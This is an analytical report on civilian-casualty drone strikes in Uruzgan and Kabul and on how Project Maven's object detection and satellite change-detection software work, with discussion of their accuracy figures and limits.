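The Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar showed the drone's video on a large screen all night. The officer on duty had been in the job for three weeks, his seniors were asleep, and the mission log has no entries for two hours. A more experienced officer took over at 7:35. He saw that the vehicles were moving away and fetched the unit's lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, who arrived shortly after eight. Cowan read the messages, watched the feed and advised that there were not enough grounds for a strike. He saw no hostile act or intent, and reasoned that anyone the screeners could recognise as a child in such poor video must be quite young. The officers agreed to send Apache helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them.

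The captain at Khod knew nothing of this. To reach him, headquarters would have had to send a chat message to the drone crew. The pilot would then have radioed the controller, who would have asked the captain to switch on a satellite phone. The captain had heard more Taliban radio traffic and concluded that two forces were about to surround him. He insisted afterwards that he had told Kandahar he was about to order the strike. The Kandahar officer said he would have stopped it. McHale's team could not settle the matter because its transcripts of the captain's reports ended at 6:50.

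Two other helicopters, small armed Kiowas, were already on their way. The captain had asked for them as a precaution, but the request had become a report of troops under fire by the time it reached their base. At about 8:45 the Kiowas attacked the vehicles with missiles and rockets. They stopped when a crew noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women and children were present, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

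The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The number of dead is uncertain. The Army made 23 payments to families of the dead, but the Los Angeles Times' *2 U.S. troops killed by ‘friendly fire’ in Afghanistan* (2011) reports that at least 15 men were killed. The command posts then took 12 hours to report probable civilian casualties, although the drone's video showed women and children at the scene, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

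McHale found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force, and called its reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He also blamed the command posts for failing to analyse the situation. McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two. The crew's commanding officer objected that the controller had been "leaning extremely far forward" before the Predator arrived. Gregory thinks both McHale and the commanding officer had a point, and the sequence of messages supports this. The crew inherited the belief that the vehicles were hostile and strengthened it over the next three and a half hours.

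### Whether overload caused the Uruzgan strike

Uruzgan nevertheless became a standard example of data overload. The New York Times blamed the strike on information overload in January 2011. ClearanceJobs' *Data Overload Bogging Down Military* (2011) gave the same explanation that month, which it attributed to the military, and quoted the view that the deaths were avoidable "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately". It also wrongly reported that the drone operator carried out the attack.

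Some evidence supports this account. The drone crew was handling video, radio, an intercom and chat at once. The captain was following intercepted messages while directing a search in which his men detained 70 people. The night officer in Kandahar usually had eight to ten operations to monitor. The scholarly article *Out of three or four in a room* argues more generally that drone imagery can burden people making urgent decisions as well as inform them.

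But overload does not seem to have been the main cause, because the crew did not miss the reports of children. The coordinator read them aloud and the crew argued about them. The crew had time to discuss the shape of a Ford Explorer's bonnet, so it also had time to ask the team in Florida how old the children were. The captain was not in a hurry for most of the morning either. McHale credited him with "tactical patience" and found that the drone crew's inaccurate reporting, along with the command posts' failures, had wasted the time he gained.

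The lawyer in Kandahar looked at the same feed and messages and reached the right answer in well under half an hour. The comparison is rough, because he was not in danger and was asking whether a strike was justified, after others had spent the night collecting reasons for one. Overload may explain some of the command posts' silence, but it explains little of what the drone crew did with the screeners' messages.

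### Kabul, 29 August 2021

A suicide bomber attacked Kabul airport on 26 August while American forces were evacuating people from it. The bombing killed at least 182 people, 13 of them US service members, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *America used airstrikes to wage war with minimal risk to its troops* (2022). Intelligence pointed to another attack within days and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

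A strike cell in Qatar picked out a car of that description. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that the cell wrongly identified him as a threat and followed him around the city. The cell watched him for eight hours, according to The Intercept (2021). It mistook his ordinary driving and stops for preparations to attack the airport. The cell believed it had to strike before the car came any closer, and a drone fired a missile at the car in the courtyard of Ahmadi's home.

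The missile killed ten civilians. Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes* lists them: Ahmadi; a 30-year-old cousin; three of Ahmadi's children, aged 20, 16 and 10; and five younger children, the oldest of whom was seven.

The military first announced that it had disrupted an attack. Witnesses disputed this, and The New York Times and The Washington Post reconstructed the day from open sources. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The August 29 Drone Strike in Kabul* (2021) describes the Times's version as almost minute by minute and expresses doubt that the truth would have come out without the two newspapers. Military documents released later show that officials knew of civilian casualties by two o'clock the next morning. The Times also obtained the drone video and published it in January 2022.

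Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike from outside the chain of command that planned it. His team interviewed 29 people, and the full report is classified, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The one-page public summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021), blames "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation of law. Said found no single person criminally negligent and described an "aggregate process breakdown", as quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

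An example with invented numbers shows how confirmation bias can make a group nearly certain that the driver of a common car is a bomber. Suppose one bomber in Kabul is driving a white Corolla, and so are 1,000 innocent people. The odds that any particular white Corolla is the bomber's are then 1 to 1,000. Watchers see its driver do five separate things, such as stopping at a house or putting something in the boot. If a bomber is twice as likely as anyone else to do each of them, the five together multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and the chance that he is the bomber is about 3 percent. Now suppose the watchers already believe there is a bomb in the car and treat each act as ten times more likely from a bomber. The same five acts then multiply the odds by 10⁵, and the watchers put the chance at 99 percent. The real intelligence may have narrowed the search far more than this, but the cell still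 had to judge how strongly each errand suggested a bomber.

Adding watchers corrects this kind of error only if they judge independently. In Kabul, everyone started from the same report about the car. In Uruzgan, the screeners' supervisor doubled the staff at every position, but the additional people saw the same narrow picture and used the same chat line to the same coordinator. The screeners disagreed with the crew but had no way to tell the captain.

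### What live viewers miss

Said's team found that a child was visible in the Kabul video two minutes before the launch. The strike cell "100% did not pick up on the child," he said, according to CBS News. In Uruzgan, by contrast, people spotted children about 40 minutes after the vehicles first appeared.

The Kabul oversight fits the British figure of 30 percent for live viewing, but that figure is poorly documented. The 1999 briefing attributes it to unnamed "recent UK studies" and does not define available intelligence, give the number of viewers or describe the footage. The briefing also argued for more review of recordings, at a time when many video systems were still analogue. The figure is fair evidence that people find more when they can replay a recording, but it is not a sound basis for estimating how much a modern crew misses.

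Reviewers also know what they are looking for. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes Said acknowledging that he had "the luxury of time to review that data over weeks", while the strike cell had hours. He added that his reviewers were predisposed to look for children. The Strategist's *Fighting assumptions* objects that this implies the people who fired were not so predisposed. The objection is a good one, because a commander can assign someone to look for children before a launch, and that idea doesn't require hindsight.

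The 30 percent figure hardly matters for Uruzgan, because the screeners extracted the vital information live and the crew weakened it or did not pass it on. Replaying the video would have helped only if the person replaying it could also have reached the captain.

### Whether AI would have saved the Kabul victims

A member of the Project Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the ten civilians killed in Kabul "would have been alive" if Maven had put its software on drone feeds without delay. Kraus (2026) quotes the post in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven. The team member blamed Google's resistance, since the company had left the project after its employees protested. Maven's software played no part in the strike. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people always promise that AI will save lives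 and "don't really specify how". Kraus replies that AI can save lives by quickly spotting civilians whom people overlook.

The child in the courtyard is a fair test of that reply. Software would have had to label a small figure as a child, or at least a person. The footage allowed this, since Said's reviewers did it. Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, though during one raid an algorithm found somebody hiding in bushes whom no screener had seen. After a correct detection, someone in the strike cell would have had to notice the alert, believe it and stop the launch within two minutes. That is possible, since the sight of probable civilians can change what people do even very late. The Kiowa crews over Uruzgan broke off their attack when they saw bright clothing. The claim is plausible in this limited sense, and a working detector might have saved some or all of the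 children.

Object detection would have helped Ahmadi much less. It labels what is in the picture, such as a car, a man or perhaps a container. Every label could have been right and the cell could still have been wrong about him, because aid workers and bombers both drive cars and load things into them. Accurate labels might even have made the cell more confident. To correct its belief, the cell needed to know who he was and whom he worked for, which a camera at that height can't record. An alert about the child would have given the cell a reason to wait, but the cell would probably have kept following him.

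Better detection would not have fixed how information was relayed in Uruzgan either. The screeners had already done what the Maven team member wanted software to do. If a program had flagged the two children instead, its alert might well have gone to the same coordinator and pilot, who would still have chosen what to tell the captain.

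## How Project Maven's software finds objects in drone video

Object detection software draws boxes around things in a video frame and names what is in each box. At a June 2017 panel that C4ISRNET covered, Colonel Drew Cukor said Maven's software would also give a confidence level for each name, alert an analyst when a chosen object appeared, and finally show the object on a map. His example was a white pickup truck, which he said was the thing US forces were chasing most around Mosul, in Iraq.

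### From labelled images to boxes on a screen

To build a detector, people first go through still frames by hand, drawing a box around every object of interest and picking its class from a fixed list. A single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven. Manson told The Wire China that the team first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes got so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried several commercial firms, with mixed results. Labelling is still a problem, and NGA, which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract solely for that work.

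The labels limit what the software can learn. The drone video from Uruzgan did not show whether a figure was a man or a woman, but the screeners typed "MAM" (military-aged male) anyway. If labellers make the same guess on thousands of training frames, the software learns to repeat it and attaches a confidence score that makes the guess look like a measurement.

The next step is to train the detector, a neural network. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a frame and puts out boxes, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1. At first the boxes are nonsense. A training program measures how far they are from the labellers' boxes and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes through the images, most boxes land roughly where a labeller would have put them. Engineers then check the network on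 labelled frames that they left out of the training.

For that check they need a rule for when a box counts as correct. The usual one is called intersection over union:

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

A perfect fit has an intersection over union (IoU) of 1, and 0.5 is a common pass mark. Suppose a person seen from a drone fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and the software draws its box 4 pixels too far to the left. The two boxes share 60 pixels and together cover 140, so the IoU is 0.43 and the box fails, even though an analyst would have found the person at once. The same 4-pixel error on a truck 60 pixels square gives an IoU of 0.88, which passes. Two teams can therefore report quite different accuracy for the same software if they use different pass marks or test on objects of different sizes.

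On a live feed, the network produces far too many boxes, most of them with low scores, so the software hides those that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, as in the earlier example of the truck and the 1,000 clips.

The first Maven software judged each video frame separately, so the box around an object could flicker, appearing in one frame and disappearing in the next. Manson described this in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The standard remedy is tracking, in which the software matches each box to a similar one nearby in the previous frame and treats the linked boxes as a single object.

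Tracking can reduce misses and false alarms together, which moving the detector's threshold can't do. In a hypothetical example, the detector catches a truck in 60 percent of frames and draws a false box on a patch of empty ground in 5 percent. If the software displays an object only when at least two of the last five frames had a box there, the truck is on the screen 91 percent of the time and the false box about 2 percent. These figures hold only if errors in different frames are unrelated, and often they aren't. A rock that resembles a building in one frame will resemble it in the next, so the tracker will keep following it while it stays in view.

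The software also makes more errors when it is used somewhere new. During training, the network learns to use anything in the images that helps predict the labels, including the background. If it has seen people only against dusty yellow ground, it partly relies on that ground to recognize them. Camera angle matters too, because a person looks like a head and shoulders from directly above but a tall, thin shape from the side. Snow or a tank that has lost its turret can also cause errors if the training images didn't include them.

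The threshold can hide this kind of failure. A truck that scored 0.9 in the desert might score 0.4 in a forest. If the threshold is 0.5, the software draws no box around the truck, and the analyst has no sign that anything is wrong. Lowering the threshold restores the box but also puts boxes around a lot of foliage. The better fix is to collect and label images from the new place and retrain the model, which takes time.

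### First deployments and Google's withdrawal

Maven grew out of a demonstration that cost $120,000. A start-up trained a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Kraus reports that the demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year. Congress provided money within two months, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

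The team met the deadline in two places. In the Middle East, it ran the software on video from the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. A few days into that trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time. After just over a week and a handful of updates, its accuracy was around 80 percent, according to a news report that Deep Blue Horizon (2017) reposted.

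The other place was Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would not upset many people, and partly because one of its members knew a commander there. The software was hard to connect to older military systems, its boxes flickered, and it was "picking up everything". *Point, click, destroy* says the software labelled clouds as flying school buses. The operators disconnected it.

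Maven then sent someone who understood drone screening to work alongside the operators, in effect as free labour, and adjust the software with them. Among other things, they had to decide whether to mark a detection with an outline or a solid blob. A blob is easy to see, but it can cover what a person needs to check, such as whether a man has a weapon on his shoulder. With this help, the operators came to find the detections of people and vehicles useful some of the time.

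By the end of 2018, Maven was in use at more than 60 sites, including at least eight in Afghanistan, where the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Its algorithms also processed text, photographs, and footage from security cameras and blimps.

That same year, Google's employees discovered that their company was supplying Maven and protested. Google decided not to renew its contract, but its algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. A small company called Xnor.ai then kept the algorithms running until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. The protest deprived Maven of a supplier it had badly wanted, and Cukor turned to Palantir for the map display that became Maven Smart System. Other vendors continued the object detection work throughout. In 2020 Maven also began training models on satellite photographs, because satellites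 are harder to shoot down or jam than drones.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Published figures for Maven's accuracy range from below 10 percent to about 80 percent. The lowest, which Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites from Manson's book, describe the first generation of models in new terrain. The figures vary partly because the models performed differently under different conditions, and partly because people use "accuracy" to mean different things.

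| Where and when | Reported result | What it seems to measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017 | About 60 percent, then about 80 percent | Share of objects that the software named correctly | Deep Blue Horizon |
| Somalia, early use | Wrong more than half the time | Share of detections that were false | Kraus |
| First models, new terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30 percent, at times below 10 | "Detection accuracy", without a definition | Bot Mutiny |
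| Afghanistan, then the Philippines | 70 percent, then 30 percent | "Success rate", without a definition | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | 10 to 30 percent | "Detection scores", without a definition | The Wire China |
| Tests in press reports from 2024 | About 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts; below 30 percent in bad conditions | Share of objects identified correctly | Press reports |
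| Ukraine, long after the first use there | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | False alarms by area | *Point, click, destroy* |

The two earliest results look contradictory, but they can both be true. Imagine video containing 100 vehicles. The software finds and correctly names 80 of them, and also draws 100 boxes around rocks. It has identified 80 percent of the objects, and 100 of its 180 boxes, or 56 percent, are wrong. The Pentagon could truthfully advertise recall of 80 percent while an operator in Somalia, looking at the same screen, truthfully complained that most of the boxes were rubbish. (The trials used different video, so this may not be the whole explanation.)

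False alarms per square kilometre is probably the most useful of these measures for planning because, unlike a percentage, it can be converted directly into workload. At ten per square kilometre, a satellite image covering 10 by 10 kilometres would have 1,000 false alarms. A person who takes five seconds to dismiss each one would need nearly an hour and a half for that image.

Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms because it had no baseline for human performance. The comparison with analysts who worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps provides one. The analysts got 84 percent of objects right, and the software got about 60 percent. These figures don't account for how much video each can view. If a unit has time to view only a tenth of its video, analysts who catch 84 percent of the objects in that tenth will find about 8 percent of those in the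 whole collection, whereas software running over all of it at 60 percent will find 60 percent. Somebody has to check the software's finds, because they include false alarms. Even so, the software's ability to cover more video is the strongest argument for Maven, and the people who ran it made a version of this argument when they objected that software and analysts were not directly comparable.

That argument depends on the software still finding 60 percent of objects after it moves, and its drop in performance between Afghanistan and the Philippines shows that it may not. The background in the Philippines was mostly green and the objects were different, and Manson says the algorithms could not recognise anything there at first. Snow and Russian armour had the same effect in Ukraine, where scores began to recover only after the team gathered satellite pictures of the tanks heading for Kyiv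 and had its vendors retrain the models. More than 1,500 algorithms went into that effort in 2021 and 2022, and about two dozen came out fit for use, according to *Point, click, destroy*. A figure such as 70 percent therefore applies only to particular software in a particular place. A unit arriving somewhere new has no good reason to rely on it until someone has tested the software there, and in the opening days of a war there may be nobody free to do that.

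More recent results are about ships. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that Maven's engineers began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale in 2023, and that in the summer of 2025 the military showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson gives no detection rate. She told The Wire China that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be" and that on a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray could interrupt the tracking. Attempts to put target recognition on the drones themselves had not succeeded. Commercial computer vision improved a great deal over these years and Maven's has probably improved with it, but the public evidence for that is the demonstration to the chairman, and demonstrations tend to be chosen to show a system at its best.

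### The man in the bushes and the vehicle near Barisha

Even when it is no more accurate than a person, the software has the advantage of examining every part of every frame, as thoroughly in the tenth hour as in the first. Observers in the prison television tests were already missing more by the second hour. The software won over sceptics in Somalia this way, by detecting a person in the bushes whom the screeners had missed. Manson told Hendrix that even the person responsible for promoting Maven there had come to think it would never work.

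*Point, click, destroy* describes a similar case, in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view as US forces were about to launch a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, the software detected him in less than a second. This is encouraging in light of the child in the Kabul courtyard, but the team already knew the shepherd was there, and the account omits how many other boxes appeared on the screen in those 40 seconds. Because the software was wrong more than half the time, a box would usually have been a false detection, such as a bush.

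US special forces attacked the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, in a night raid that killed him. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, but Maven's software correctly detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm. The detection led the ground commander to call in an attack on three men who seem to have had nothing to do with al-Baghdadi.

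About 300 metres from the compound, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press with coffee and pumpkin seeds. Helicopters fired on them, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, aged 35, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Shabibi combines Manson's account of the detection with Barakat's account to NPR and treats the vehicle in each as the same one, which is likely given the time and place.

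The software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. If it had missed the vehicle too, the three men might well have got home. But as with Ahmadi's car in Kabul, a correct label could not show who was inside, and the belief that the men were a threat came from people in the middle of a dangerous raid. Hiding close to a raid, as the man in the bushes did, is at least some evidence of being involved in it, and much stronger evidence than driving past.

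At the 2017 panel, Cukor said he hoped the next stage of the software would recognise activities, so that it would identify three people digging a hole in the middle of nowhere as people planting a bomb. But the digging alone would not show their purpose, since farmers dig holes too.

### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

Supporters of Maven say that it protects civilians. Shabibi's article, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, is the first attempt to test this against casualty records. It compares Airwars' data on alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017, when Maven arrived, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, and the bottom row follows from them:

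| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

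The rise in the rate, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, a gap that large would still occur by chance perhaps one time in four. The rise in the number of strikes is far too large to be chance, so it must have another cause.

Shabibi's article lists several other changes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Because the rules changed before December 2017, some strikes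 in the "before" period took place under the looser rules, which makes the comparison even less clear.

Later years offer a rough check because the rules and the software changed at different times. According to Common Dreams, the United States carried out 48 strikes in Somalia in Barack Obama's eight years as president, 63 in 2019 alone under Trump, and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. Strikes fell under Biden even as Maven spread through the armed forces. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that they reached a record 124 in 2025, after Trump returned and lifted restrictions again. These counts are only totals and come from different sources than Airwars' counts, but they rise and fall with the rules and the president much more closely than with the software.

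It is hard to see how Maven could have more than doubled the number of strikes. The operators in Somalia disconnected it soon after it arrived, so nobody was using it for some part of the "after" period, and Manson told Hendrix that it remained "extremely shonky" for years. It might have contributed later, since it was meant to find more targets faster.

The death counts also have problems. Airwars works largely from local reports, which it grades for reliability. Its running total, *US Forces in Somalia*, puts the minimum number of civilian deaths since 2007 at 91, counting only incidents with fair or confirmed evidence. The two periods in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104, although they cover only four years. Presumably the comparison includes weaker allegations, or Airwars has revised its records. Official figures are no more reliable, and probably less so. The Intercept (2020) reported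 that in early 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, though its internal files listed allegations of at least 18 killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. The US total has since risen to five deaths.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the data support that conclusion. The data also don't show that Maven increased harm, although many readers will take the headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), to mean that it did. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Somali figures provide no evidence for that claim.

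Settling the matter would require comparing strikes that relied on Maven's detections with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not have the records to do so. A US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

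## How software detects change in satellite images

Change detection software compares a new satellite picture with an older one of the same place and reports where they differ. Most places look the same from one day to the next, so a person only has to look at the differences. An object detector like Maven's instead searches a single picture for things it has been trained to recognise.

Commercial satellites made change detection practical by returning to the same places often. Planet, a company in San Francisco, photographs almost all of the Earth's land about once a day at 3 to 4 metres per pixel. That is enough to show a new building, but not whether a vehicle is a tank or a lorry. Vantor, formerly Maxar's imagery business, takes pictures with 30-centimetre detail and says it can return to some places up to 15 times a day. A day of its imagery would already take an estimated 85 years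 to view. More frequent visits add images but little new information, since fifteen pictures of a quiet airfield mostly show the same thing, and comparing the images removes most of that repetition.

### From two pictures to a list of changes

The software usually works through six steps:

1. It aligns the pictures, shifting and stretching one until fixed points such as road junctions fall on the same pixels in both.
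2. It corrects for light and viewing angle. It rescales the brightness so that unchanged ground has similar values in both pictures, and uses a terrain map to remove distortion from hills.
3. It compares the pictures, either pixel by pixel or by features that a neural network has learned.
4. It applies a threshold to decide which differences count.
5. It groups neighbouring changed pixels into patches and drops the smallest.
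6. It classifies each patch, for example as a new building or cleared forest. Some systems skip this step.

The simplest comparison is subtraction:

D(x, y) = |I₂(x, y) − I₁(x, y)|

The software flags a spot as changed if D, the size of the difference between its brightness in the older picture (I₁) and the newer one (I₂), is above a threshold T. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and T is 40. If grass with a brightness of 90 becomes concrete at 180, the difference is 90, so the software flags it. Unchanged concrete that falls into shadow might drop from 180 to 60, and the software flags that too. A green tarpaulin with a brightness of 100, spread over the grass, differs by only 10, so the software does not flag it.

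Paired neural networks, usually called Siamese networks, reduce both kinds of error. Two identical copies of one network process the old and new pictures. Each copy turns its picture into a grid of features, which are numbers that summarise the texture, shape and surroundings of a spot as well as its brightness. Another part of the network compares the two grids and gives each pixel a change score between 0 and 1. Engineers train the whole network on pairs of pictures in which people have marked the real changes. People don't mark a shadow that has moved across a car park, so training adjusts the network until such shadows have little effect on the score.

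Some networks report only whether a pixel has changed. Others also produce a land-cover map for each date, so an analyst can see farmland turning into buildings. Nearly all of these networks use the paired design, according to *MaskSCD* (2026). An older approach labels each picture separately and then compares the labels, but the mistakes from both pictures add up (Bou, Vincent and colleagues, *Remote Sensing Change Detection via Weak Temporal Supervision*, 2026). If the software labels 95 percent of pixels correctly as "building" or "not building", and its errors in the two pictures are unrelated, about 9.5 percent of unchanged ground will appear to have changed.

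### False alarms and misses

Shadows change length with the time of day and the season. A 20-metre building casts a shadow of about 12 metres when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon and 43 metres when it is at 25 degrees. With half-metre pixels, the difference is a dark strip more than 60 pixels long. Snow, ploughing and falling leaves can alter a whole image at once.

Parallax, the apparent shift of an object when the viewing angle changes, also causes false alarms. A satellite looking down at a slant of 25 degrees sees the roof of the same building about 9 metres away from its base. If the next picture is taken from the opposite side, the roof seems to move 18 metres. Aligning the ground in the two pictures does not correct this, because the roof is above the ground. Small alignment errors also create false change at the edges of objects. If one picture is one pixel out of place, a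 shed 10 pixels square gets two strips of false change, together equal to a fifth of its area.

The software can also miss slow change, because the difference between one picture and the next may always be below the threshold. Suppose the software ignores patches smaller than 100 square metres, and a heap of earth outside a tunnel grows by 15 square metres a week. A weekly comparison will never flag the heap, but comparing today's picture with one from seven weeks ago will. *Flow-CDNet* (2025) proposes a network for both slow and fast changes, though using an older comparison picture is simpler.

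Camouflage affects change detection differently from object detection. Putting a net over a clearing changes the image, and the software may well flag it. Once the net is up, vehicles can come and go beneath it and the images will still match. A building's use may also change without any visible difference. If a militia moves into a furniture warehouse and keeps the same roof, walls and car park, the software will correctly report no change, but an analyst who relies on that result will be wrong about what the building is used for.

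### A million tiles a day

Small error rates produce a lot of work at this scale. Suppose the software compares a million tiles a day, each 256 pixels square. With half-metre pixels, they cover about 16,400 square kilometres, slightly less than Kuwait. Suppose too that 1,000 tiles contain a change that matters, that the software flags 900 of them, and that an analyst needs 30 seconds to check each flagged tile. The workload then depends on the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of the other 999,000 tiles that the software flags by mistake:

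| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Tiles to check | Analyst hours a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 50,850 | 424 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 10,890 | 91 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,899 | 16 | 47% |

Checking every tile would take 8,333 hours, so a filter with a 1 percent false-alarm rate saves about 99 percent of the work. Reviewing the tiles it flags still takes about 15 people, each working six hours a day, and eleven out of every twelve tiles they open contain nothing that matters. The filter also misses 100 changes, which are among the 989,110 tiles that nobody opens.

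Precision is this low because real changes are rare. In one of the test sets that Bou and colleagues released, about 70 percent of the image pairs show new buildings. If changes were that common among the tiles, the same software with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would have a precision of 99.5 percent. A unit that expects the same precision in real use will have far too few analysts.

### Benchmark results and unfamiliar places

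Researchers have tested change-detection software on public benchmarks, including two older ones, xBD and SpaceNet 7. xBD, from 2019, contains satellite pictures of buildings before and after disasters, with grades for the damage. SpaceNet 7, from 2020, covers about 100 places in two years of monthly Planet pictures, and software must track each building as it appears. Both have some military relevance, but people chose the places because something was happening there.

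The designs have improved less since then than the number of new ones suggests. *A Change Detection Reality Check* (Corley, 2024) found that the U-Net, a plain network design from 2015, was still among the best. The largest recent comparison, *A comprehensive and trustworthy benchmark of AI methods for change detection* (Tomanič, Baudhuin and colleagues, 2026), trained ten designs on ten datasets under identical conditions. The best average score, 0.79, also went to an older design, a paired U-Net from 2018 that started from weights trained on ordinary photographs. A 2026 design scored 0.77. The paper also describes a popular version of one dataset in which about 85 percent of the test patches had leaked into the training set, so some of the earlier reported progress was not real.

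Even the 0.79 score overstates how well the software finds changes. The score is mean intersection over union, the overlap measure used for detection boxes, applied to pixels. It normally averages one figure for changed pixels and another for unchanged pixels, which are easy to classify. If the unchanged pixels score 0.95, an average of 0.79 means the changed pixels score 0.63. On BANDON, a set of aerial pictures taken at a slant, the networks with pre-trained weights averaged 0.54, which on the same assumption means only 0.13 for changed pixels. Three networks trained from scratch scored about 0.48 there. If about 4 percent of the pixels had changed, a program that never reported any change would score the same.

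Shrinking the pictures probably contributed to the poor BANDON scores, along with the slant. Tomanič and colleagues reduced every picture to 256 pixels square, which turned BANDON's 0.6-metre pixels into pixels almost 5 metres wide. Networks seem able to handle seasonal variation when the training pictures include it, since the best network scored 0.94 on a dataset designed around it.

Accuracy falls more when the pictures are unlike those the software was trained on. Bou and colleagues, funded by the French defence ministry, measured this with F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Their network, trained on French aerial photographs, scored 68.7 out of 100 on similar photographs of other French places. It scored 13.6 on S2Looking, a set of slanted satellite pictures of mostly rural areas. A rival method scored higher on the French photographs, at 77.7,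 but scored 4 on S2Looking.

Resolution also affects accuracy. The French method reached an F1 of 79 on its main test set with aerial photographs at 0.2 metres per pixel, but 23 with satellite pictures at 1.6 metres per pixel. A building covers 1/64 as many pixels at the coarser scale.

S2Looking is probably the closest of these tests to military use, in which analysts watch remote places from whatever angle the satellite offers. The best version of the French method had an overlap score of about 0.10 on S2Looking without any local training, 0.27 after training on 1 percent of the labelled local pairs, and 0.41 after training on 30 percent. An intelligence agency with a large archive may do better than these academic teams, at least in places where somebody has labelled examples.

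### What NGA buys and what it sends out without human review

NGA, the US government's imagery agency, buys much of its change detection as a service, paying companies for findings as well as pictures. Its main contracts for this are Luno A and Luno B. NGA listed general change detection among the subjects when it invited bids for Luno A (NGA, 2024). It can spend up to $490 million in total under the two five-year contracts. By July 2025 it had placed six orders worth about $71 million in total, based on the amounts in NGA (2025).

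The largest order, for $24.4 million, went to the satellite company BlackSky to detect aircraft, ships, ground equipment and railcars, and changes in them, "at specific areas of interest". Ursa Space Systems won $21 million for alerts about objects that change or move, and $13.8 million for a service that Whitworth said tracks oil production and storage. BlackSky said it later won an order for automated detection of changes caused by human activity. Vantor has a $5.3 million order to report changes to roads, vegetation and buildings, following a pilot project in Reynosa, Mexico, according to Payload's *Vantor Wins $5.3M Luno B Contract From NGA*. The agency's announcements give no accuracy figures for any of these services.

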